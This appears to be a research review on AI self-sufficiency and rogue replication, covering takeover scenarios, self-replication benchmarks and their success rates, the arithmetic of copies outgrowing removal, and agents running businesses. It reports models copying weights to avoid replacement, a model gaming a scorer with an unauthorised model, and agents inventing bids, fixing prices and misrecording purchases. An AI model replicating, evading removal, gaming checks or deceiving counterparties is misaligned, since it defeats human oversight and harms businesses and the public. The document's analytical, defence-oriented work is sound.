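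It also leaves room for disasters short of extinction. Cotra accepts that AIs might take control of the world while still relying on people for key physical jobs, or might trick or force people into building what they lack. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. The copies would have no bodies but could earn money, rent more hardware and recruit human allies. The essay grants the usual objection that people could unplug the servers, which would make things harder for the AIs, but expects so large a population to find a way round it. That is a guess about many AIs acting together, and it would be much less plausible for a few copies on rented machines.

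As long as AIs need people to maintain them, people have bargaining power. Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, notes that humanity might deliberately delay AI self-sufficiency to keep this advantage, but warns that the delay could cause conflict if people had built AIs that try to preserve themselves.

### Living off the human economy

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe four levels by which an agent might reach digital persistence, living on computers and power that people still maintain:

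1. A person supplies its accounts and pays its bills, and can end it by stopping the program.
2. It earns at least as much as it costs to run and controls its own money, but the company hosting it can still switch it off.
3. It rents other computers and starts copies there faster than people can shut them down.
4. It also changes its own methods when websites change their rules or a way of earning money dries up.

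Even a level 4 agent buys everything it needs from people, so no amount of progress through these levels would make it physically self-sufficient.

The definition must also specify what counts as a copy. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires a complete working replica, including the weights, the surrounding code and the software environment, which the agent sets up on other machines without human supervision. Many agents don't hold their own weights and instead send requests to a model that a company runs. Such an agent can copy only its instructions and notes, and every copy stops working if the company blocks it. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends monitoring traffic to the few companies that run the strongest models.

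An agent that relies on the human economy is vulnerable in other ways too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models in February could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computers.

"Persistent" also has weaker meanings. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) separates several, including remembering a conversation, resuming a paused task, keeping a learned skill and keeping permission to act after the original job is over. A company that advertises a persistent agent may mean only that it remembers conversations. Permission matters most, because an agent that still holds passwords and a payment card can go on acting after everyone has forgotten about it. It doesn't need a wish to survive, because scheduled jobs and an organisation's reliance on a service are enough to keep a process going, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*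 (2026) points out.

### How many people an AI still needs

Cotra expects a weaker endpoint, between digital persistence and full self-sufficiency, to be more useful for policy. It is defined by how many people a given population of AIs needs to keep going and how skilled those people must be. She guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people. She would like someone to map the whole chain from mines to data centres and track the answer to the question "How many humans could drop dead today without affecting the AIs?"

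An AI that needed the help of tens of millions of people could not secretly coerce them all, but it might be able to bribe, threaten or persuade a few hundred. The risk of a takeover could therefore rise sharply long before the number of people it needed reached zero.

Cotra asks whether millions of robots and a thousand unskilled workers might be enough, if each worker wore a camera and took directions from the AI through an earpiece. Lee thinks a thousand workers is far too few, because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world. A mine in Chile, for example, needs someone on site even if a machine does 99% of the work there.

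Skill matters because experts are hard to replace. If a thousand labourers refused to work, an AI could look for replacements, but it could not easily replace the engineers who know which settings keep a particular chip-making machine running. Lee suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that AIs may learn this unwritten knowledge while companies automate the work, or become good enough at experimenting to rediscover it. The first argument is stronger for well-paid jobs in chip factories than for obscure jobs further up the supply chain, where companies have less reason to train an AI.

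Yamakawa tried earlier to account for different amounts of help. He listed 21 technologies that an AI would need to maintain itself, from self-repair to finding raw materials, and considered each with people on site, with remote support only, and with no support. But his finding that full independence could take over a century is weak evidence, because it rests on difficulty ratings that language models produced in 2024.

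### Removing the people, then the machines

A later post in Planned Obsolescence defines three stages of automation by how removing the people or the AI would affect a sector's output. At *adequacy*, the AI can produce some output without people, however little. At *parity*, removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people would. At *supremacy*, removing the people would increase output.

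Suppose a sector's output is 100 with both people and AI. The last three rows are invented:

| Case | Output without the machines | Output without people | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming today | less than 10 | 0 | not yet adequate |
| Sector A | 20 | 5 | adequacy |
| Sector B | 10 | 40 | parity |
| Sector C | not needed for the test | 103 | supremacy |

The two losses in sector A, 80 and 95, add up to more than 100 because people and machines depend on each other. A farm would harvest very little without tractors and nothing without farmers. A large gain from machines is therefore no evidence of adequacy. AI could write nearly all of a company's code, and the company could still produce nothing if its staff left.

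Chess has reached supremacy, since a computer plays better without a human partner. Buterin defines superintelligence in nearly the same way, but for work in general, as the point at which human involvement no longer adds anything. Cotra had earlier defined the full automation of AI research as the point at which dismissing a leading company's entire technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%, a figure she calls arbitrary. Her threshold is somewhat beyond parity, and Sector B would fall far short of it.

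The result of a removal test depends on how long the test lasts. An automated factory may run unattended through the night, then stop at the first serious jam. The test has to continue until stored supplies have run out and machines have begun to break. Its designers also have to say how many extra AI agents may replace the people, because a system that fails with ten agents might keep running with ten thousand.

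AIs could reach adequacy in making AI hardware without being quite self-sufficient. Suppose they run on 10 million chips, 10% of which fail each year, and factories make 4 million new ones a year. If production without people fell to 5% of that level, the factories would make 200,000 chips a year, while a million would fail in the first year. The stock would shrink towards 2 million, where failures would equal production. The AIs would survive, but they wouldn't meet Cotra's definition, which requires them to multiply, until they found a way to raise production.

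### How much a weak sign should change one's mind

The *likelihood ratio* measures how weak or strong a sign is. It is the probability of seeing the sign if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' rule then gives the effect on the odds:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

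Here $H$ is the hypothesis, for example that some AI system can now persist without its operators, and $E$ is the sign. The left side is the odds of $H$ after seeing the sign. The right side is the odds beforehand times the likelihood ratio.

If someone starts at a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, a sign with a likelihood ratio of 2 moves the odds to 2 to 99, or about 2%. Five independent signs of that strength would multiply the odds by 32 and raise the probability to about 24%, so weak signs can add up. But five news stories about one incident count as a single sign, so the probability would still be about 2%.

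The absence of a sign can be more informative than its presence. Suppose the number of working robots would rise sharply in 90% of futures in which AI is becoming self-sufficient, and in 60% of other futures, because robots are useful anyway. Seeing a sharp rise would then multiply the odds that AI is becoming self-sufficient by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, while not seeing one would multiply them by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25.

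Forensic scientists use the same measure. According to SWGDAM (2025), an American working group on DNA analysis, a ratio above 1 supports the first of two competing hypotheses, often the prosecution's. Under a European guideline quoted by NIST, the American standards institute, scientists judge the strength of the findings without saying which hypothesis is true. Keeping those two judgements separate would also help in arguments about AI. Two people may agree that an incident doubles the odds, but if they started at 1% and 20%, they will end at about 2% and 33%.

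DNA laboratories can estimate their ratios from large databases. There are no known cases of self-sustaining AI to count, so any ratio for it is a judgement. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists and rated twelve traces that an AI outside human control might leave, using only "high", "medium" and "low". When they published in June 2026, there was no confirmed case to check the ratings against. They rated round-the-clock activity at superhuman speed lowest because it is easy to mimic. Any scheduled program behaves that way, so the ratio is close to 1.

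### Candidate signs

| Group | Sign | What it would show | Innocent explanation | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | An agent starts a working copy of itself on a second machine | It can do one necessary step | Testers supplied the machine and told it to | Copies on computers it obtained itself, still running after months of attempts to remove them |
| Copying | An agent turns up on servers nobody approved | It may have spread by itself | An employee or an automatic backup put it there | Logs showing that the agent chose the servers and arranged access |
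| Income | An agent earns money online | Somebody will pay for its work | Its owner finds the customers and pays the bills | Months of covering every cost, including failed attempts, with no person supplying money or accounts |
| Research | AI writes most of a laboratory's code | It speeds up part of the work | People choose the experiments and catch the mistakes | Progress continues for months on a project that people have left |
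| Physical production | Sales of humanoid robots grow quickly | Manufacturers can make bodies in large numbers | Buyers want them for research or display, and people repair them | Robots maintain one another, and fewer people are needed for each unit of output |
| Physical production | A chip factory runs for a shift with nobody inside | Routine operation needs no one on site | Engineers prepared it and will fix it in the morning | It recovers from serious breakdowns for months without human help |
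| Unprompted conduct | An agent obtains computing power it was not given | It will go beyond its instructions | It was trying to finish its task | It keeps the computers after the task is over and hides them |
| Unprompted conduct | An agent works around an attempt to stop it | It may resist being shut down | Its instructions stressed finishing the job | The same behaviour in varied settings where nothing in the task rewards it |

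A sign can be fairly strong evidence for one hypothesis and worthless for another. Copying onto a second machine is necessary for most kinds of digital persistence, so its likelihood ratio for that hypothesis might be 3 or 5. For the hypothesis that AI could maintain a power grid, the ratio is close to 1. Robot sales are evidence for the power grid hypothesis but not for digital persistence, since an agent running on rented servers doesn't need robots.

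Whether results from different systems can be combined also depends on the hypothesis. If one model can copy itself and another can earn money, neither has been shown to persist by itself. But Cotra defines self-sufficiency for a whole population of AIs, in which one system could run the mines and another the chip factories, so results from separate systems may together count as evidence of self-sufficiency.

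The income and copying rows don't measure whether an AI would use these abilities without being told to. What an AI does unprompted is evidence of this, but it is unusually easy to misread. Robert Wiblin, discussing METR's 2026 risk report, describes a model whose instructions called for GPT-3.5. It noticed that the scorer checked only the output, so it searched online for a free AI model and used that instead. Models often work under limits on computing power, and training rewards them for finishing, so a model may take extra resources simply to complete its task. This explanation makes such behaviour weaker evidence that the model wants to survive. It is less reassuring about control, because the model has still taken the extra resources. Digital persistence also doesn't require a motive to survive. Qu and colleagues expect that people might release a self-funding agent deliberately, for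 profit or as an experiment.

### Why the first crossing could go unnoticed

No company would hand a whole sector to machines that had only just become adequate. In sector A, doing so would cut output from 100 to 5. The owners would keep their staff, so the machines would not run alone and there would be no event to record. By the time a company did remove its staff, the AI would probably be far more than adequate.

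Cotra thinks AI research may already be near this point. Her best guess is that progress would stop within weeks if agents replaced every human researcher. But she can't rule out that tens of thousands of agents, writing mostly bad code for years, would eventually advance the field a little. She also expects a period in which robots do most of the physical work, people still help occasionally, and nobody knows whether those people are essential.

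The share of work that machines do is a poor guide to when this happens. Lee expects machines to do 95% to 99% of the work in many jobs, with people doing the rest. If every stage of a supply chain is 99% automated but needs a person for the last 1%, the chain still produces nothing without people once stocks run out. A small improvement, such as a robot that can clear a jammed conveyor, might then be enough for the chain to produce something without people, and even the robot's manufacturer might not realise.

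Companies could learn more by removing people from one part of the chain for a limited time, such as a single production line for three months. A failure would show which jobs still need people, but a success would be harder to interpret because the line would still receive parts, electricity and replacement machines from places where people work. A short trial could also make the AI look less capable than it is. Output might fall to zero in the first month and recover later as the machines learned to do the jobs people had done, if the power stayed on long enough.

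## Testing whether an AI can copy itself and keep running

Researchers can test part of digital persistence by running an agent on one computer and checking whether a working copy appears on another. By late 2026, several agents had passed such tests. A pass means less when the researchers have already done much of the job for the agent.

### Why evaluators split replication into stages

An AI that spreads by itself has to get access to a computer, obtain its own weights, use them to set up a working copy on that computer, and keep the copy running when people try to remove it. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published RepliBench, a benchmark with tasks for each stage.

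There are good reasons to test the stages separately. A realistic test of the whole sequence would mean releasing a self-spreading program on the internet. A failed attempt also doesn't show how close the agent came, whereas separate scores show which stage limits it. Different organisations also guard different stages. For example, cloud companies check who rents their computers, while AI developers protect the weights.

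RepliBench has 20 groups of tasks. In Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the review of earlier work reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of them. This measure gave the model ten attempts and counted one success as enough. An agent that succeeds only 7% of the time would also score above 50%:

$$1 - (1 - 0.07)^{10} \approx 52\%$$

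The UK AI Security Institute has since followed 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at setting up a copy on the new computer and keeping access to it.

The tasks are simplified versions of the real ones, and the institute thought these models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions. For example, the benchmark includes identity checks like those banks and cloud companies use, but models in early 2026 still couldn't reliably pass the real checks. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute adds that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could replicate, or that it would try to unprompted.

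### Why single stages mislead

To replicate, an agent has to succeed at every stage in the same attempt. If $p_1$ to $p_4$ are its chances at each stage, given that it got through the earlier ones, its overall chance is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4$$

| Success at each of four stages | Success at all four |
|---|---|
| 60% | 13% |
| 80% | 41% |
| 95% | 81% |

If copying itself takes four stages, an agent that passes each stage 80% of the time will complete all four only about 41% of the time. Raising the pass rate at each stage to 95% about doubles the number of complete copies, so modest improvements at each stage can cause a sudden rise in overall success.

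Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes one such study in his newsletter. The AI agent found a weakness about 80% of the time, exploited it in about 53% of those cases, and then copied itself 88% of the time using ready-made tools. Its success rate averaged 74% across the three stages, but it completed all three only about 37% of the time.

Multiplying benchmark scores in this way gives only a rough estimate. Each benchmark task starts from a clean state that the evaluators prepared, but in a real attempt the agent has to work with whatever it left behind at the previous stage, which can make the true success rate lower than the estimate. The true rate could also be higher, because an agent that succeeds at one stage on a given machine may be more likely to succeed at the others. If the agent passed all four stages on the same 80% of machines and failed on the rest, its overall success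 rate would be 80% instead of 41%.

Retries also help. With two independent attempts at each stage, an 80% chance of passing a stage rises to 96%, and the chance of passing all four rises to 85%. How many retries an agent gets depends on whether anyone notices the failures. A failed file transfer on an unwatched machine only delays the agent, but a failed identity check may get the account closed.

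### Palisade's test of the whole sequence

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, published a test that combined most of the stages in one run. They gave an agent a single instruction to get into a second computer and set up a working AI there, and then left it alone. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

| Model | Weights it copied | Successful runs | Rate |
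|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 of 48 | 33% |

Opus 4 came out in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. Most of that rise, from 16% to 81%, came in the last three months. Each model had 36 runs, so either figure could be off by ten points or more, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. Palisade recorded eight milestones in each run. If they were all equally hard, a rise from 16% to 81% overall would mean the success rate at each milestone rose from about 80% to 97%.

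Palisade had the Claude and GPT agents copy Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model that anyone can download, instead of themselves, because their developers keep their weights private. The 81% figure therefore leaves out stealing the weights, which may be the hardest stage for a closed model. It also applies only to the first generation of copies, because the copies that Opus 4.6 made were Qwen agents, which would spread at Qwen's much lower rate.

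The rates in the table also exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, and counting those as failures would lower its rate from 33% to 15%. Excluding refusals makes sense for measuring what a model can do, but an estimate of how often such an instruction would produce a copy should include them.

Like the institute, Air and colleagues found that the later stages were harder for Qwen3.5-122B. The agent gained full control of the second computer in 64% of runs, went on to locate the files it needed to copy in 26%, and produced a working copy in 19%. They also cite an earlier test in which a smaller, older Qwen model succeeded 70% of the time when researchers gave it direct access to the second computer. Success rates therefore differ between tests partly because the tests start at different stages.

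Palisade then checked whether the copies could make further copies. Starting from successful first copies, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 9% of the time at the second step and 6% at the third. If each step got one attempt, all three would succeed about once in a thousand tries:

$$0.19 \times 0.09 \times 0.06 \approx 0.1\%$$

In a separate run, Qwen3.6-27B completed three steps in a row. Given one instruction, it spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, at which point Palisade stopped it. This shows that such chains are possible, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often they would succeed.

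The test conditions favoured the agent. Each target computer had one easy weakness, no defences and enough power to run the model, and the researchers told the agent where to find each target. The test measured the first three stages, with the second made easy, but left out the fourth because nobody was looking for the copies or trying to remove them.

Palisade also measured only what agents can do when told to. Air and colleagues cite experiments by Zhang and colleagues, in which more than half of the tested models tried to replicate under operational pressure. They also cite experiments by Meinke and colleagues, in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after being told that they would be replaced. The UK institute reported no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Both sets of findings can be true, because the experiments Air and colleagues cite were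 set up to give models a reason to copy themselves.

### Anthropic's study of small models on cheap devices

Palisade's open-weight models ran on data-centre processors, which are expensive and usually have an owner who would notice a stranger using them. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (12 October 2026), Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic examined whether an AI could do without such processors. They looked at household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes, which are often badly secured.

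The first of the study's two main parts concerns hardware. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that the researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, across 15 TV boxes costing about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second. A smaller model, with 9 billion parameters, got an AI model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried.

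In a simulated network of eight Android devices, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 copied itself to all eight in four out of five trials. According to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*, GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model tested that completed the whole evaluation. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

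No single model succeeded in both parts. The 26-billion-parameter model fits on the boxes but can't yet replicate from start to finish, while GLM-5.2 can replicate in the simulation but isn't one of the small models that might run on such devices. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) summarises critics' objection that the experiments don't show self-replication because the model in control was running somewhere else. They are right that the term doesn't apply, because a self-replicator has to run on the machines it captures, or it will stop when someone turns off the computer it started from.

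Zhou and Freeman also made the devices trivially easy to break into, so they call the result an upper bound on real-world success. The 80% figure is imprecise even for the simulation because it comes from only five trials.

### The projection for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman project that, if small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2's level in the simplified test by the end of 2026. They add that small replicators that carry their own weights "may be possible soon after". A Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, made the stronger claim that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of the year. The original projection is about a test score, and a model that passed the test would still have to break into real devices.

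Palisade's tests give some independent support for the trend. Palisade compared Qwen models from two successive generations, each with 35 billion parameters. The older model gained control of the target in 36% of runs and never produced a working copy. The newer one gained control in 81% and produced a working copy in 13%. The increase in copying comes from only four successes and could be luck, but the increase in gaining control is too large for that.

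The projection hasn't been confirmed, and its deadline hasn't passed. La Nouvelle Tribune reported in November that GLM-5.2 was still the only open model to have managed the full evaluation. To confirm the projection, a model of 30 billion parameters or fewer would have to reach all eight devices in the same simulation about as often as GLM-5.2 did. If no model does this by early 2027, the projection will have been wrong about the date, though perhaps only by months.

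Even a small model that passed would run very slowly on this hardware. A group of 15 boxes produces 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day, and would need a month to fill Astra's context window. Zhou and Freeman therefore expect such a replicator to take days to double. That is slow for malicious software, but it could still produce many copies over several months.

### When copies outnumber losses

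Whether a population of copies grows depends on how fast new ones appear and how fast existing ones disappear. Let $b$ be the number of new working copies that each copy makes per day, and $d$ the fraction of copies lost per day, whether because someone removes them, a machine breaks or a bill goes unpaid. Starting from $N_0$ copies, the expected number after $t$ days is

$$N(t) = N_0 \, e^{(b-d)t}$$

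The population grows if $b$ is greater than $d$ and shrinks if it is smaller. When it grows, the doubling time is $\ln 2/(b-d)$.

Suppose each copy makes 0.30 new copies a day. The only difference between the two rows is the rate of loss.

| Losses per copy per day | Change in numbers | 100 copies after ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | double in about 7 days | about 110,000 |
| 0.35 | halve in about 14 days | about 3 |

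Defenders therefore have to keep removing copies faster than new ones appear, but they don't have to find every copy at once. A moderate change in detection or vigilance can switch the number of copies between rapid growth and decline.

$b$ depends on how often an agent tries to copy itself as well as on the success rates in Palisade's table. An agent that succeeds 6% of the time and tries five times a day makes 0.30 copies a day, the same as one that succeeds 81% of the time and tries once every 2.7 days. A low score on a replication test is therefore reassuring only if attempts are slow, expensive or likely to get the agent caught.

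A single copy may also die out by chance before it spreads, even when conditions favour growth. If copying and loss happen at random at these constant rates, the chance that all descendants of one copy disappear is $d/b$. With $b = 0.30$ and $d = 0.20$, that chance is about 67% for one starting copy and about 2% for ten. One failed escape is therefore only weak evidence that the next would fail.

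METR described the danger in similar terms in 2024, calling it *rogue replication*. According to Air and colleagues' summary, METR defined agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. Acquiring resources raises $b$, and evading shutdown lowers $d$. Published tests have measured resource acquisition much better than shutdown evasion, because measuring losses properly would require a network with real defenders trying to find the copies.

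Ordinary malware gives some idea of how high $d$ might be. Anthropic's study uses the example of Mirai, a program that infected large numbers of household devices. When internet providers quarantined infected customers, 92% of infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% when nobody notified the customers. If infections disappeared at a steady rate, that rate was about 0.18 a day with quarantine and 0.10 without notification.

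An AI replicator that would double every four days if nobody removed it has a $b$ of about 0.17. It would slowly shrink under quarantine and double about every nine days without quarantine. One with a $b$ of 0.35, which would double every two days if nobody removed it, would grow even under quarantine. Mirai's figures may not carry over to an AI that reacts to being removed. But an AI spread over 15 boxes would be more fragile than Mirai, because under quarantine it would lose a box about every nine hours and need a steady supply of spares.

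### How much the remaining barriers hold

Anthropic's researchers, quoted by Cybernews, think replication might take three forms: a slow "digital slime mold" on badly secured devices, a powerful model that quickly breaks into data centres, or a model that cheats people out of computing credits. Each form would face different barriers.

*Identity checks and payment* matter to an agent that rents its computers, but they don't stop one that takes over other people's machines, which is presumably why both Palisade and Anthropic tested that route. Renting legitimately has an advantage, though, because a customer who pays on time attracts little attention and so has a low rate of loss.

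Hardware is the main obstacle to self-replication for the most capable models. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, security expert Watkins says that a model as powerful as Mythos can't feasibly replicate itself at present because it needs too many resources. Zhou and Freeman don't dispute this for the largest models, but they argue that small models are becoming capable enough to make large ones unnecessary. Palisade's results support this argument, since Qwen3.6-27B succeeded more often than the older Qwen3.5-122B while using half as many processors.

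There are also many small devices. Kimwolf, a conventional malicious program, infected more than two million of them, mostly Android TV boxes. At 15 boxes per copy, that many could run about 130,000 copies of an AI if every box were suitable and stayed connected.

Experts disagree most about detection. Those consulted by Live Science expect that moving hundreds of gigabytes of weights across a company's network would produce a lot of suspicious traffic. This is convincing for a well-run company that monitors its network, but much less so for a TV box in somebody's living room, where the files would be smaller and nobody monitors the traffic. However, Kimwolf and Mirai were both found, and a device that runs an AI model all day may well become slow enough for its owner to replace it.

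Zhou and Freeman stress that people could not switch off this kind of replicator from one central point. That makes removal harder, but the Mirai figures show that thousands of separate removals can work if internet providers cooperate. Over the next few years, how quickly providers and manufacturers respond may matter as much as the models' capabilities.

Agents that copy only their instructions and notes avoid the hardware problem and are hard to spot in network traffic, though the company that runs their model can still block them. A forum essay on such agents, *personality self replicators*, mentions a project whose developers claim it lets agents run copies of themselves on a network without central control. According to the essay, the project is probably a cryptocurrency scam, but a working version could plausibly appear within a year.

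AI companies have given replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from its thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company releases a model. Anthropic's warning in October doesn't necessarily contradict this, because its rules cover its closed models, while the warning was about small open ones. But companies can't use release rules to recall open models, since anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep running them for as long as they can pay for the computer and electricity.

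## Testing whether an AI can pay for its own running

An AI could avoid paying for computers by taking over other people's, but if it stays within the law, it has to earn what its computers cost and keep earning it after its starting money runs out. Several agents have managed this in simulated businesses. In published tests with real money, most have made losses, and the one shop that began to make a profit relied on a lot of human help.

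### The break-even condition

An agent's true profit over a period is

$$\Pi = R - C - T - L - H$$

- $R$ is what customers pay, after refunds. Gifts and investments don't count.
- $C$ is the cost of computing.
- $T$ is the cost of tools, stock, rent and wages.
- $L$ is what the agent loses through fraud, mistakes and fines.
- $H$ is what any free help from people would have cost at normal wages.

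The agent covers its own running costs if $\Pi$ stays above zero over many months and it never runs out of cash during that time.

$H$ is the easiest term to overlook. Suppose an AI-run shop has $500 a month left after its other costs, but an engineer spends ten unpaid hours a month fixing the AI's mistakes. At $60 an hour that help is worth $600, so the shop really loses $100 a month.

### What the computing costs

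Suppose an agent runs an open model on a rented server with eight chips, for example at $2 to $3 per chip-hour. Rents vary between providers and change often, and each extra dollar per chip-hour adds $70,080 a year to the rent.

An agent that uses a closed model pays by the token instead. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, as Willison noted at its release.

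| Set-up | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Eight chips at $2 an hour each | $384 | $140,160 |
| Eight chips at $3 an hour each | $576 | $210,240 |
| One chip at $2 an hour | $48 | $17,520 |
| One chip at $3 an hour | $72 | $26,280 |
| Astra, reading 10 million tokens a day and writing 1 million | $150 | $54,750 |

To cover the cost of the cheaper eight-chip server, a freelance agent would need about two accepted projects a day at $200, the median project price in the Remote Labor Index. The best agent before Astra had a 16% success rate, so it would have to attempt about twelve projects a day.

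An agent running on a model small enough for one chip needs only an eighth of the income it would need with the large model. But it would be worse off if the small model could complete only a tenth of the paid work. Paying by the token suits an agent that works only part of the day.

### Simulated vending machines

*Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, was the first well-known test of whether a model can run a business. They founded Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of businesses to see what goes wrong. In the test, an agent runs a simulated vending machine. Each step, such as ordering stock or setting a price, is simple, but performance often got worse over long runs.

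The current version, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The agent starts with $500, and its score is its final bank balance. In September 2026 Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* listed GPT-6 Astra first with an average of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a good human strategy would make about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's result.

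Astra's gain comes to $41 a day, less than the rent on a single chip in the table, but that rent overstates its running cost because one vending machine wouldn't keep a server busy all day. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the test, puts the output of a run at 60 to 100 million tokens, which would cost $3,000 to $5,000 at Astra's price. The text the model reads could add about $4,000. Astra would therefore still make a profit in the simulation, even if Andon Labs hasn't already deducted a charge for tokens.

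A lawful business might earn less. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids during the test. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels, which are illegal in most countries, in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved more honestly than earlier models and earned less. One model isn't enough to show that honesty caused the lower earnings. But a real agent that lied to suppliers would risk lawsuits and closed accounts, and the test's final balance doesn't account for those risks.

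Other researchers have since built simulated supermarkets and online stores. *AutoVend* (2026), one of the newest, tests how an agent's performance changes when it has more sites to run.

### Project Vend

In spring 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers. Andon Labs acted as the wholesaler and charged an hourly fee for restocking.

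Claudius lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time it told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. When an employee questioned its discount for Anthropic staff, who were nearly all its customers, it announced that it would end discount codes, then brought them back within days.

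A second phase, with newer models, went much better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports in its December update that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, and had to check prices and delivery times before quoting a price. A second agent, added as chief executive, helped less. It cut discounts by about 80%, but approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

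People still checked every purchase, delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and rescued the agents from bad deals, including an onion contract that would have broken a 1958 US law. Anthropic doesn't put a price on all this work, so its profit chart doesn't show whether $\Pi$ was above zero.

The customers had also grown tired of tricking the machine. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls that *Wall Street Journal* reporters talked one in their newsroom into giving away its entire stock. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described a different weakness in an agent called Vendo at Anthropic's office. When it received dozens of requests before a conference, Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and then ordered everything the night before the event.

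### A shop on Union Street

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a public shop in San Francisco. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna, an agent that runs on Claude, $100,000 and a payment card. Luna designed the range of books, candles and food, and hired the staff. It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

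Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that Luna was down $62,000 after four months. Rent accounts for $30,000 of that if it came out of the same budget, and some of the rest was probably a one-off cost of opening. Luna had estimated that the shop needed to earn about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian report based on Bloomberg's. That estimate looks low for San Francisco, since rent takes half of it and leaves about $250 a day for wages, stock and computing.

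Some of the losses may come from the choice of shop, since many human owners would fail to cover that rent by selling candles and board games. Luna clearly caused other problems. It approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that it had forgotten the lateness policy it had written. One employee told *The New York Times*, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation."

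Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm through an agent called Mona. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes the café as a success in its headline, but a café can be busy without covering its costs.

### Online businesses with no staff

*7 AI models ran real businesses* (Bottleneck Labs, September 2026) describes a test of whether AI models could make money online. Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven leading models a computer and $300, with instructions to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, none had earned anything. Together they had run up $2,833 in computing costs, or about $135 a day each, and spent another $360 on purchases.

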